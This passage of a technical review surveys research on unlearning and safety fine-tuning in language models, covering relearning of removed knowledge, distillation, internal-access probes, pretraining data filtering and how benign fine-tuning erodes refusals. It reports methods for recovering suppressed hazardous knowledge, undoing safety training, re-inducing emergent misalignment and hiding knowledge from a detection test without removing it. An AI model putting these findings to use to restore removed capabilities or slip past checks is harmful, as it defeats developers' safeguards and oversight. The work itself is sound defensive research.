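Once the outputs fit the new data, there is little consistent push left. The gradient still varies from one batch of examples to the next, so the weight keeps moving, but in random directions. Let $s_i$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently at each step. The average squared distance after $t$ steps is

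$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}s_i\Big)^2\right] = \eta^2\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[s_i^2] + \eta^2\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j] = \eta^2 t$$

Each $s_i^2$ is 1, and the products of different steps average to zero. The typical distance is therefore $\eta\sqrt{t}$, and random drift covers the distance $d$ in

$$t_{\text{slow}} = \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}$$

The table shows the result for a weight that has to move by 0.01, at the three learning rates that Luo and colleagues tested.

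| Learning rate | Steps under a consistent push | Steps by random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00003 | 330 | 110,000 |

A learning rate ten times lower makes suppression ten times slower and the loss of representations a hundred times slower. The experiment matched both predictions. The curves for the deleted rules in the output coincided across learning rates when the researchers multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate $\eta$, and the curves for the representations coincided when they multiplied it by $\eta^2$.

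They also tested whether continued suppression was causing the representations to decay. They changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of any token that was already very improbable. The output then levelled off, but the representations decayed exactly as before, which supports random drift as the cause.

Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the loss of representations and, when the pull was strong enough, prevented it for the whole run. The deleted rules still disappeared from the output on schedule. The $\Omega$ term in many unlearning methods exerts a similar pull, so it may protect the knowledge they are meant to remove. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, sped up the loss of representations when it was strong enough.

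In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide separate support for the first formula. They fine-tuned small English models on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of performance. As they lowered the learning rate, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps settled at a constant value. The models also forgot less English at lower rates. Random drift could explain this, because over $d/\eta$ steps it moves a weight by about $\sqrt{\eta d}$, which shrinks as the learning rate falls.

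### Relearning before and after the drift

If the representations of deleted rules survive suppression, a model should relearn those rules quickly until drift destroys the representations. Luo and colleagues tested this by returning fine-tuned models to the full grammar at different points. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the output again, and compared the count with that of a model that started from random weights.

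Between the two timescales, the models relearned the upper three levels much faster than the random model learned them. After the representations were gone, the models relearned only the top level faster than the random model, and relearning the other three took longer than learning them for the first time. These results come from a single run.

At every point, the fine-tuned network relearned the bottom level more slowly than a random network learned it. A random network needs only a few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. This slower relearning meets the definition of anti-savings, even though the model may have kept everything it knew about the rule. Relearning also became slower while the representations were still intact, because longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules ever less probable. Slow relearning can therefore result from deep suppression as well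 as from erasure.

The comparison with a random network also has a weakness, because that network has to learn the whole grammar, including the rules the fine-tuned model has been using all along. Some of the fine-tuned model's advantage may come from already knowing those rules. A model trained only on those rules would be a better comparison.

Luo and colleagues included this kind of comparison in an experiment with real languages. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps. At that point, its internal activity still distinguished French sentences from shuffled ones, but it did so less well later.

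After 100 steps of English training, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much French training as a model trained only on English. That English-only model learned French faster than a randomly initialized network, which confirms that using a random network as the baseline makes savings look too large. The same separation between output and representations appeared with English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French.

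The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues kept some savings after much longer training in a second language. By one measure, they had lost the first language completely, since their accuracy was 25.9% and would have been 25.4% if they had ignored the sound altogether. They still relearned it in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had first learned a third language. The saving over never-exposed models was only slightly larger, at 14%, so most of the benefit was specific to the lost language.

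The internal trace of the lost language also stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates, although the learning rate stayed constant and random drift should have kept eroding it. One explanation is that the second language used many of the same basic sound features, so training on it kept them in place. By contrast, nothing in the restricted grammar required the deleted rules. The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because savings of 14% would be easy to miss in a single run of the French experiment.

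### The same outputs, different relearning

Unlearning could in principle make a model's outputs match those of a never-exposed model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a model to see how it would relearn.

The researchers trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. The English-only model, which they called the *oracle*, showed what perfect removal of Korean would look like. They then used *distillation*, training two "student" models to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher", in this case the oracle. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

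The training program measured the disagreement between teacher and student as

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the next token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the student's. $D$ is zero only if the two agree on every token. It fell close to zero for both students, on Korean text as well as English.

Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Arithmetic models showed the same pattern when the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

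Since the students gave nearly the same outputs, the difference must come from their weights. This fits the argument from spare dimensions, because training only has to move a student that starts from the bilingual model to the nearest weights that produce the oracle's outputs, which can leave most of its Korean in place. Audits of publicly released unlearned models therefore can't rely on outputs alone.

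The bilingual student had also received more training than the other two models, which might have helped it learn any new language. Training a student that started from a model of English and a third language would test this. The third-language comparison by Plantinga and colleagues suggests this general benefit is small, at least for speech.

Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of what a model has stored. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that relearning speed also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the outputs are identical. Trying ten learning rates accounts for differences in overall scale, but not for differences in scale between parts of a network.

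### Unlearned models and filtered training data

Two other studies compared unlearned models with models whose training data the researchers had filtered to remove most of the unwanted material. Both studies used an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted material in a random direction.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an unlearned model needed at most 50 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350. This saving is far larger than the 18% that Zhou found for single facts. The removed capability was much broader, and unlearning is usually short, so random drift has little time to damage the representations behind the capability.

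The size of the saving also depends on the comparison model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports how much medical text it took for models with 1.8 billion weights to regain medical knowledge. A model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model, but one trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering by document can miss medical passages in other texts, so the document-filtered model may have had some exposure to the subject. The gap between unlearning and filtering grew with model size.

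### Distillation into fresh weights

The student that started from random weights suggests a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into this student. The student learns only from that model's outputs, so it can't pick up any Korean that remains in the old weights without affecting those outputs.

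With all three unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model never trained on it. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, the teacher produced by RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and it solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, a skill it was supposed to keep.

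Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. The network is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and keeps none of its old weights at $\alpha = 1$. Distillation then repairs the network by training it on the outputs of the version without noise. Adding more noise made relearning slower, but the repair then took more compute. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much compute. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data had to be labeled as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

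The method worked less well at removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. The treated model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

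## What unlearned language models retain

Lee and colleagues could copy the outputs of a model that had never been exposed to the target. Developers rarely have such a model in practice, and they usually judge unlearning by asking the unlearned model questions about the target.

### Unlearning methods and the limits of test questions

Some unlearning methods raise the model's error on the target material. Gradient ascent does this without limit and can damage the model's writing in general, so a successor called NPO lowers an answer's probability less forcefully once the answer has become unlikely, as Xu and colleagues explain. Other methods train the model to refuse or to give a substitute answer. RMU and similar methods disrupt the model's internal activations on the target material while trying to preserve them on other material.

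A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" scores zero even if nothing else in it has changed, so low scores after unlearning don't show that the material was deleted. Song, Liu and colleagues also note in *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) that storing the weights at lower precision can restore much of the lost material, because the rounding wipes out the small changes that unlearning made.

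Tests can also overstate what a model retains. Some attacks can make a model produce text it never learned, so Xu and colleagues recommend trying the same attack on strings the model has never seen. Suppression can also go too far. In a benchmark comparison they describe, the GradDiff method suppressed the target strongly but scored badly on privacy because it left the model too different from one that had never seen the target.

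### Internal access in 398 public models

Song and colleagues examined 398 publicly released models that other researchers had produced using eight unlearning methods. The models had first learned invented facts about fictitious authors from a benchmark called TOFU, then unlearned the facts about a tenth of those authors. Because the facts are invented, a model trained only on the remaining authors has never been exposed to the unlearned facts.

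Their measure, J-Access, tests whether an answer that the model doesn't give can still be read from its internal activity. They ask about an author without naming them, and keep only the questions for which the model produces no part of the name. They then look at the activity in the middle and later layers. A language model converts the activity near its output into a score for every token it could produce. Earlier activity has a different form, so Song and colleagues first multiply it by a matrix that estimates its average effect further on:

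$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{late}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activity in layer $\ell$, $h_{\text{late}}$ is the activity in a later layer, and the average is over ordinary text. If any piece of the author's name ranks among the ten highest-scoring tokens, at any of the layers and positions they check, they count the name as accessible. They compare the share of accessible names, $A$, with the shares in the original and never-exposed models:

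$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

A score of 1 means the unlearned model has as much access as the original model, and 0 means it has no more than the never-exposed model. Suppose the name is accessible for 60% of the questions in the original model, 10% in the never-exposed one and 45% in the unlearned one. The score is then (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.7.

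| Method | Approach | Above never-exposed level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Raises error, more gently as answers become unlikely | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | Trains a preference for "I don't know" over the real answer | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent plus training on material to keep | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Simplified NPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
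| AltPO | Trains a preference for substitute answers | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| RMU | Disturbs internal activity | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on an adjusted version of its own outputs | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | Trains "I don't know" as the answer | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| All models | | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

The typical unlearned model had closed less than a third of the gap to the never-exposed one. Some models would land slightly above the never-exposed level by chance, so the 73% that were significantly above it are better evidence than the 85%. The method made a large difference. IdkNLL typically left access unchanged, while the typical NPO model had no more access than the never-exposed one. Models made with the same method also varied widely. Many models that passed the usual tests of forgetting still had raised access.

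The measure seems to detect something specific to the forgotten authors, since the signal was absent for similar authors the models had never seen. It also agreed fairly well ($\rho = -0.72$) with a separate measure that transplants internal activity to test how deeply a model has deleted something.

### What access predicts

To test whether access matters for relearning, Song and colleagues trained a sample of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about the remaining authors. They gave the never-exposed model the same training to control for what any model would learn from it.

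Models with more access recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). A model counted as recovered when its average probability of the right answers about the other authors reached half its original level. Access predicted the amount of recovery less well. Its correlation with the share of answers recovered beyond those in the never-exposed model was 0.35 across all the models and 0.45 within methods. The correlation rose to 0.71 when the measure included words from the answers as well as the authors' names, but it was only 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting. The measure is therefore least informative about the models a developer would be most likely to release.

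Access also didn't predict which facts would return. The version of the measure that the researchers chose in advance scored 0.504, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's original probability of answering correctly scored 0.582, which is also close to guessing. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few authors reopens it for the rest. The same thing happens in a linear network when forgetting moves the weights in a direction common to all items.

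Song and colleagues tested whether training a model to lower its J-Access score would remove the knowledge, using three runs per setting. The strongest penalty reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after relearning rose from 28% to 39%. The transplant measure hardly changed. The training had apparently made the knowledge harder to detect with the test without removing it.

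Other models in the study resisted relearning. On the transplant measure, 2.5% of answers returned in GradDiff models with deep deletion, compared with 80% in those with shallow deletion. For RMU models, the figures were 0% and 70%. Existing methods can therefore sometimes remove invented facts fairly well. However, the models had learned these facts during brief fine-tuning, and knowledge that a model acquires throughout pretraining may be harder to remove.

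### Sentence form and the return of unlearned material

An unlearned model can recover forgotten material from training data that does not contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a small amount of loosely related text can be enough. For example, after training on general information about the Harry Potter series, an unlearned model reproduced memorised passages from the books word for word.

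A later benchmark, BLUR, sorted relearning data by topic and concluded that topics closer to the unlearned material bring back more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with this comparison. The datasets differed in size, so a fixed number of passes gave the model more updates on the larger ones. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when researchers measured recovery. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. In some models, then, almost any further training may weaken the suppression of unlearned material.

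They then separated the effect of topic from that of sentence form, using the fictitious authors in TOFU. A model unlearned ten authors, and after relearning they tested whether it would again give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the usual wording, but about authors the model had never unlearned.

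Training on the questions with the familiar wording restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long training on the questions about the same authors restored no names, although those questions contained them. Training on the questions about other authors restored names within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but training on the familiar wording could restore them completely.

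According to Yoon and colleagues, this happens because an answer such as "The full name of the author is..." consists mostly of wording that many answers share, and unlearning raised the error on this wording more than on the names. Training on the same wording with other names then restored the shared wording, and the model could produce the old names again.

However, the two relearning sets differed in task as well as form. Only one gave the model practice in naming an author from a description, which the test also required. The experiment shows that topic matters less than people had assumed, but it can't fully separate the effect of a question's wording from that of its task.

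Varying the wording of the unlearning questions should help if shared wording is the weak point. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the target questions in many ways before unlearning. This cut the similarity between the unlearning and relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22 on a character-by-character measure that runs from 0 to 1. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, the names did not return. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage. The average score on authors the model should remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions, though both scores are low. The relearning questions still used the original wording, so the result shows less about how the model would respond to varied relearning data.

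### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that ordinary unlearning creates one *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses all the target material, so relearning any part of the material removes the inhibitor. They tried to create several inhibitors by unlearning in stages. With the material divided into parts A, B and C, the model first unlearns A while practising B and C, then unlearns A and B while practising C, and finally unlearns all three. Relearning C should remove the last inhibitor but leave the earlier ones that suppress A.

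In a simple classifier, layered unlearning worked in only one direction. Relearning B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored B almost completely. In a very small transformer, layered unlearning gave some protection in both directions.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, using a multiple-choice test as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25%. They retrained the model on some parts of the test, using either the questions or plain text on the subject, and tested it on the other parts. The table shows the results for RMU when they retrained on a single part.

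| Relearned part | Tested part | Questions: ordinary | Questions: layered | Plain text: ordinary | Plain text: layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Layering protected the earlier parts when the model was retrained on the later ones, most clearly when it relearned C and was tested on A. It didn't protect the later parts when the model was retrained on the earlier ones, and accuracy on them was usually a few points higher than after ordinary unlearning. Most of the benefit also shrank when the retraining used plain text. So the protection depends on which part of the material an outsider has, and in what form.

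The method also needs careful tuning at every stage, and the model has to distinguish each part from every other, which means three pairs for three parts but 45 for ten. Still, the one-way barrier supports the idea of a shared inhibitor, because stronger suppression alone should have protected all the parts equally.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer can avoid leaving hidden knowledge in a model by never training it on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text on biology that could be misused. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8 to 9% of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to check some of these documents before removing them. Filtering took less than 1% as much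 computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give them the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material. This difference would make sense if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still there, whereas a filtered model has little to recover. Teaching the model false information in place of the missing facts did not clearly add protection.

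O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use information supplied with a question, and that none of their combinations of safeguards resisted every attack. Someone who can run a hundred training steps can also run ten thousand without much difficulty, although good training material may be hard to obtain. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which measure it imperfectly. On the original version of their main test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone.

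In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction in compute. The token-filtered model still learned to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model.

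*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the effects of filtering seem to last for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering was fairly easy to reverse in models of proteins rather than language. Filtering may be less durable for narrow topics and simple tendencies because even a perfectly filtered model, which has never seen the material, can learn them quickly.

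Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to raise the amount of training needed above that level. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but after every 50 ordinary updates they added one update of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical research text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

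| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

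In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as much retraining after suppression during pretraining as after document filtering alone. This looks like anterograde interference, since training in the opposite direction slowed later learning. A worse starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the RMU-treated model of the same size started with a larger error on medical questions than the suppressed model but needed only a fourteenth as much retraining.

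The absolute numbers are small, however. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. The measure may also make relearning look easier than it is, because a model can get better at predicting research papers by learning their style and vocabulary. That could partly explain why document filtering seems so much weaker here than in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, who measured how well models answered questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining and measured the error on medical questions instead, the suppressed model remained worse than the document-filtered one, but by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered one.

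## How safety fine-tuning is reversed and restored

A small amount of later training can weaken the refusals a model learned in safety fine-tuning, even if the new data are harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two open models on ordinary instructions. Afterward, attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 12.7% of the time with one model, up from 2.1%, and 9.8% of the time with the other, up from 3.2%.

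Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some attribute it to the amount of pretraining, others to the narrow range of answers that safety training teaches, the shape of the error surface, or the last layers of the network.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are *elastic*, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour. They treat a model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. The pretraining data and the safety data compete for the model's limited capacity, and adding new data worsens the fit to both. Under certain assumptions about the data, the damage to each set is inversely proportional to its size:

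$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} = |D_{\text{safe}}|\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a data set and $\Delta$ is how much further the model's outputs move from it. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the safety set, the fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, because the same force stretches the weaker one more.

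The derivation treats the model as compressing all the data at once, so the order of training makes no difference. In real networks, order matters a great deal. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the ones because it had learned the twos more recently, not because there were more of them. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether dataset size outweighs recency.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later versions had also received more training, which might have made them better at fitting any answers of this kind.

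In a second experiment, they trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then trained them in the opposite direction. The models with more safety training started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. Models trained to continue film reviews in a positive or negative tone showed the same pattern. The safer models had more safety to lose, which could explain the faster loss but not the lower end point. This is the reverse of anterograde interference in people, where longer practice at one adaptation slows the learning of its opposite.

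The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and versions of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Larger models and those with more pretraining lost the trained behaviour faster at first, then more slowly.

Elasticity predicts the effect of pretraining, but so does the simpler explanation that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, as the experiments on overtrained models suggest. A sensitive model would lose its safety training quickly even if it had no particular tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

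Bach and colleagues tested more directly which way fine-tuning moves a model. They sorted harmless examples by the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly each example pushes the weights to change. Training on the examples with the largest gradients weakened safety most. It also left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one, as elasticity predicts. After training on only moderate-gradient examples, attacks succeeded 5.8% and 4.9% of the time, about half as often as after training on a random selection. A developer can therefore limit the damage by leaving some examples out.

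The evidence from the weights is weaker. In the last layer, the largest gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than moderate ones did, but the middle layers showed no difference.

### The alignment score and its two terms

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how a single update changes a model's behaviour. Their *alignment score* $S$ is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt drawn from a given set. "Acceptable" can mean safe, positive in tone, or even misaligned, depending on the behaviour under study.

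The calculation is easiest to follow for a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. Let $a_i$ be the probability that it picks answer $i$ when it gives an aligned answer, and $b_i$ the same probability when it gives a non-aligned one. The overall probability of answer $i$ is then

$$\pi_i = S\,a_i + (1-S)\,b_i$$

The network computes a number called a *logit* for each answer and converts the logits into probabilities. If answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the training data, one update changes its logit by $\eta(p_i - \pi_i)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This assumes that training on one answer doesn't directly change the logit of any other. For small updates, the alignment score then changes by

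$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\sum_i (a_i - b_i)(p_i - \pi_i)$$

Substituting the expression for $\pi_i$ splits the sum into a driving term $D$ and a rebound term $R$:

$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\,(D + R)$$

$$D = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i, \qquad R = -S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2$$

The driving term is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound term depends only on how the model currently answers. Its sums of squares measure how little those answers vary. A sum is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses among ten answers with equal probability.

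Suppose the score is 0.9 and the sum for non-aligned answers is 0.1. If the model chooses equally between two refusals, the sum for aligned answers is 0.5, and

$$R = -0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.44$$

With ten equally likely refusals, that sum is 0.1, and

$$R = -0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$$

The factor $S(1-S)$ is 0.09 in both cases, so the rebound term lowers the score 5.5 times as fast in the model with narrow refusals.

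If the driving term in this simplified formula is zero, the score moves towards the point where the two parts of $R$ balance. With these sums of squares, that point is 0.17 for the narrow refusals and 0.5 for the varied ones, whatever the score was before safety training. So despite its name, the rebound term is not a memory of pretraining. If the training data match the model's own answers exactly, the two terms cancel and nothing changes.

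The full formula covers every token of an answer and includes a matrix describing how much training on one text changes the model's outputs on another. Pretraining can influence the score through this matrix. Huang and colleagues assume the matrix's overall pattern stays stable during fine-tuning, which is most plausible when training is short. They can't measure the two terms directly in a large language model, so their experiments test only the general predictions.

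### Narrow and varied refusals

One prediction is that models trained on less varied refusals should lose them faster. Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The first contained a single repeated refusal, the second ten stock refusals, the third ordinary safe answers from another model, and the fourth those same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or technical.

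Models trained on more varied answers became safer. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied answers lost that safety faster during later training, whether that training opposed the refusals or used harmless instructions unrelated to safety.

The sets differed in content as well as wording, and either difference could explain the result. An ordinary safe answer may give the reasons a request is harmful, while a stock refusal does not. An experiment that varied the wording but kept the reasons the same would show whether variety alone makes the difference.

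### Faster restoration of safety and misalignment

Huang and colleagues also tested for savings. They first trained models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time, the longest eight times the shortest. They then trained the models in the opposite direction until their scores returned to their starting level, and finally repeated the original training.

Safety scores fell quickly in the second stage, regardless of how long the first had lasted. Huang and colleagues then picked checkpoints whose scores were within half a percentage point of the starting level. From there, models with longer earlier safety training regained safety faster. Models trained on film reviews showed the same effect in both the positive and negative directions. They present the results only as curves, so it is hard to say how much retraining the longer earlier training saved.

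Misaligned behaviour also came back faster. Here the first stage trained models on bad advice, which can cause *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training makes a model misbehave far beyond the subject of that training. Training on good advice in the second stage brought misbehaviour back to within three percentage points of its starting level. The match was looser because the test had only 44 prompts. When training on bad advice resumed, models that had trained on it for longer in the first stage became misaligned again sooner. A repaired model can therefore behave normally and still be easier to misalign than one that was never misaligned.

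The driving term in the formula accounts for this. Suppose two models refuse equally often, each with a score of 0.2, and the safety data consist of four equally common refusals. One model spreads its safe answers evenly over 20 possibilities, including those four, so $D$ is 0.05. The other has trained on the four refusals before, and they still make up half of its safe answers, so $D$ is 0.125. If the non-aligned answers are also spread over 20 possibilities, the second model's score at first rises nearly twice as fast.

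Huang and colleagues looked for such a remnant in Gemma-2-2B by measuring, at matched scores, the probability it assigned to the answers from the first stage. For the safe answers, the average log-probability per token was about 0.23 nats above the original level after the shortest training and 0.34 after the longest. These increases make each token about 26% and 40% more probable on average. The result was similar in all three repetitions. The film reviews showed a smaller remnant that also grew with training, while the trend for misaligned answers was less regular.

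A pull towards pretraining can't explain this remnant by itself, although Huang and colleagues consider the two ideas compatible. The models' probabilities had not returned to baseline even though their behaviour had. Some of the remnant, and some of the faster relearning, may come from general practice with this kind of data. A control group trained for equally long on an unrelated behaviour would help rule that out.

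The same reasoning might explain why Hu and colleagues could restore unlearned material with loosely related text. Unlearning may make a model express the knowledge less often without changing what the model says when it does. Huang and colleagues limit this explanation to knowledge acquired during fine-tuning and to unlearning methods that work directly on the model's outputs, so it doesn't cover RMU.

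### Curvature that steers training towards safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training on an unrelated task can start out harmless but later shift the model's weights in directions that safety depends on. This might be unexpected because a model has billions of weights, and if safety depends on only a few directions among them, an update for an unrelated task should barely affect it.

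A model with two weights shows how. Suppose safety depends only on weight $y$, while the new task at first calls for a change only in weight $x$. After training for a time $t$, $x$ has moved a distance $t$. If each unit of movement in $x$ changes the slope of the task's error along $y$ by $c$, then $y$ also begins to move, at a speed of $ct$. By then it has moved $ct^2/2$. If the harm to safety grows with the square of that distance, with sharpness $\lambda$, it equals

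$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Doubling the length of training multiplies the harm by 16, whereas it would multiply the harm by only 4 if the task had pushed $y$ directly from the start. Safety could therefore seem stable for a while and then collapse.

Springer, Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof requires that safety depends on a few sharp directions, that the first updates barely move the weights along them, and that the curvature of the new task bends later updates towards them. The loss of safety, which they call inevitable, is so only if all three conditions are met. The proof covers only the early part of training and, in its simplest form, assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned.

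Their experiments used two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, and seven data sets that ranged from harmless to openly harmful. The researchers confirmed that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions and calculated an *overlap score*, which measures how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the data sets that did more damage, with one exception. The score did not clearly track the damage when they trained only a small set of added weights.

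The overlap score shows where the weights ended up, but not how they got there. A task whose updates directly affected safety from the start could produce the same score. The experiments did not measure the bending, because that would take too much computing. They also did not test whether the harm grew with the fourth power of training time.

### Refusals overridden in the last layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. They gave Llama and Qwen models extra safety training until the models refused every harmful request in a test. After brief fine-tuning on harmless data, the models answered between 60% and 86% of these requests. This is much more damage than Bach and colleagues found, so the amount of damage clearly depends on the details of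 training.

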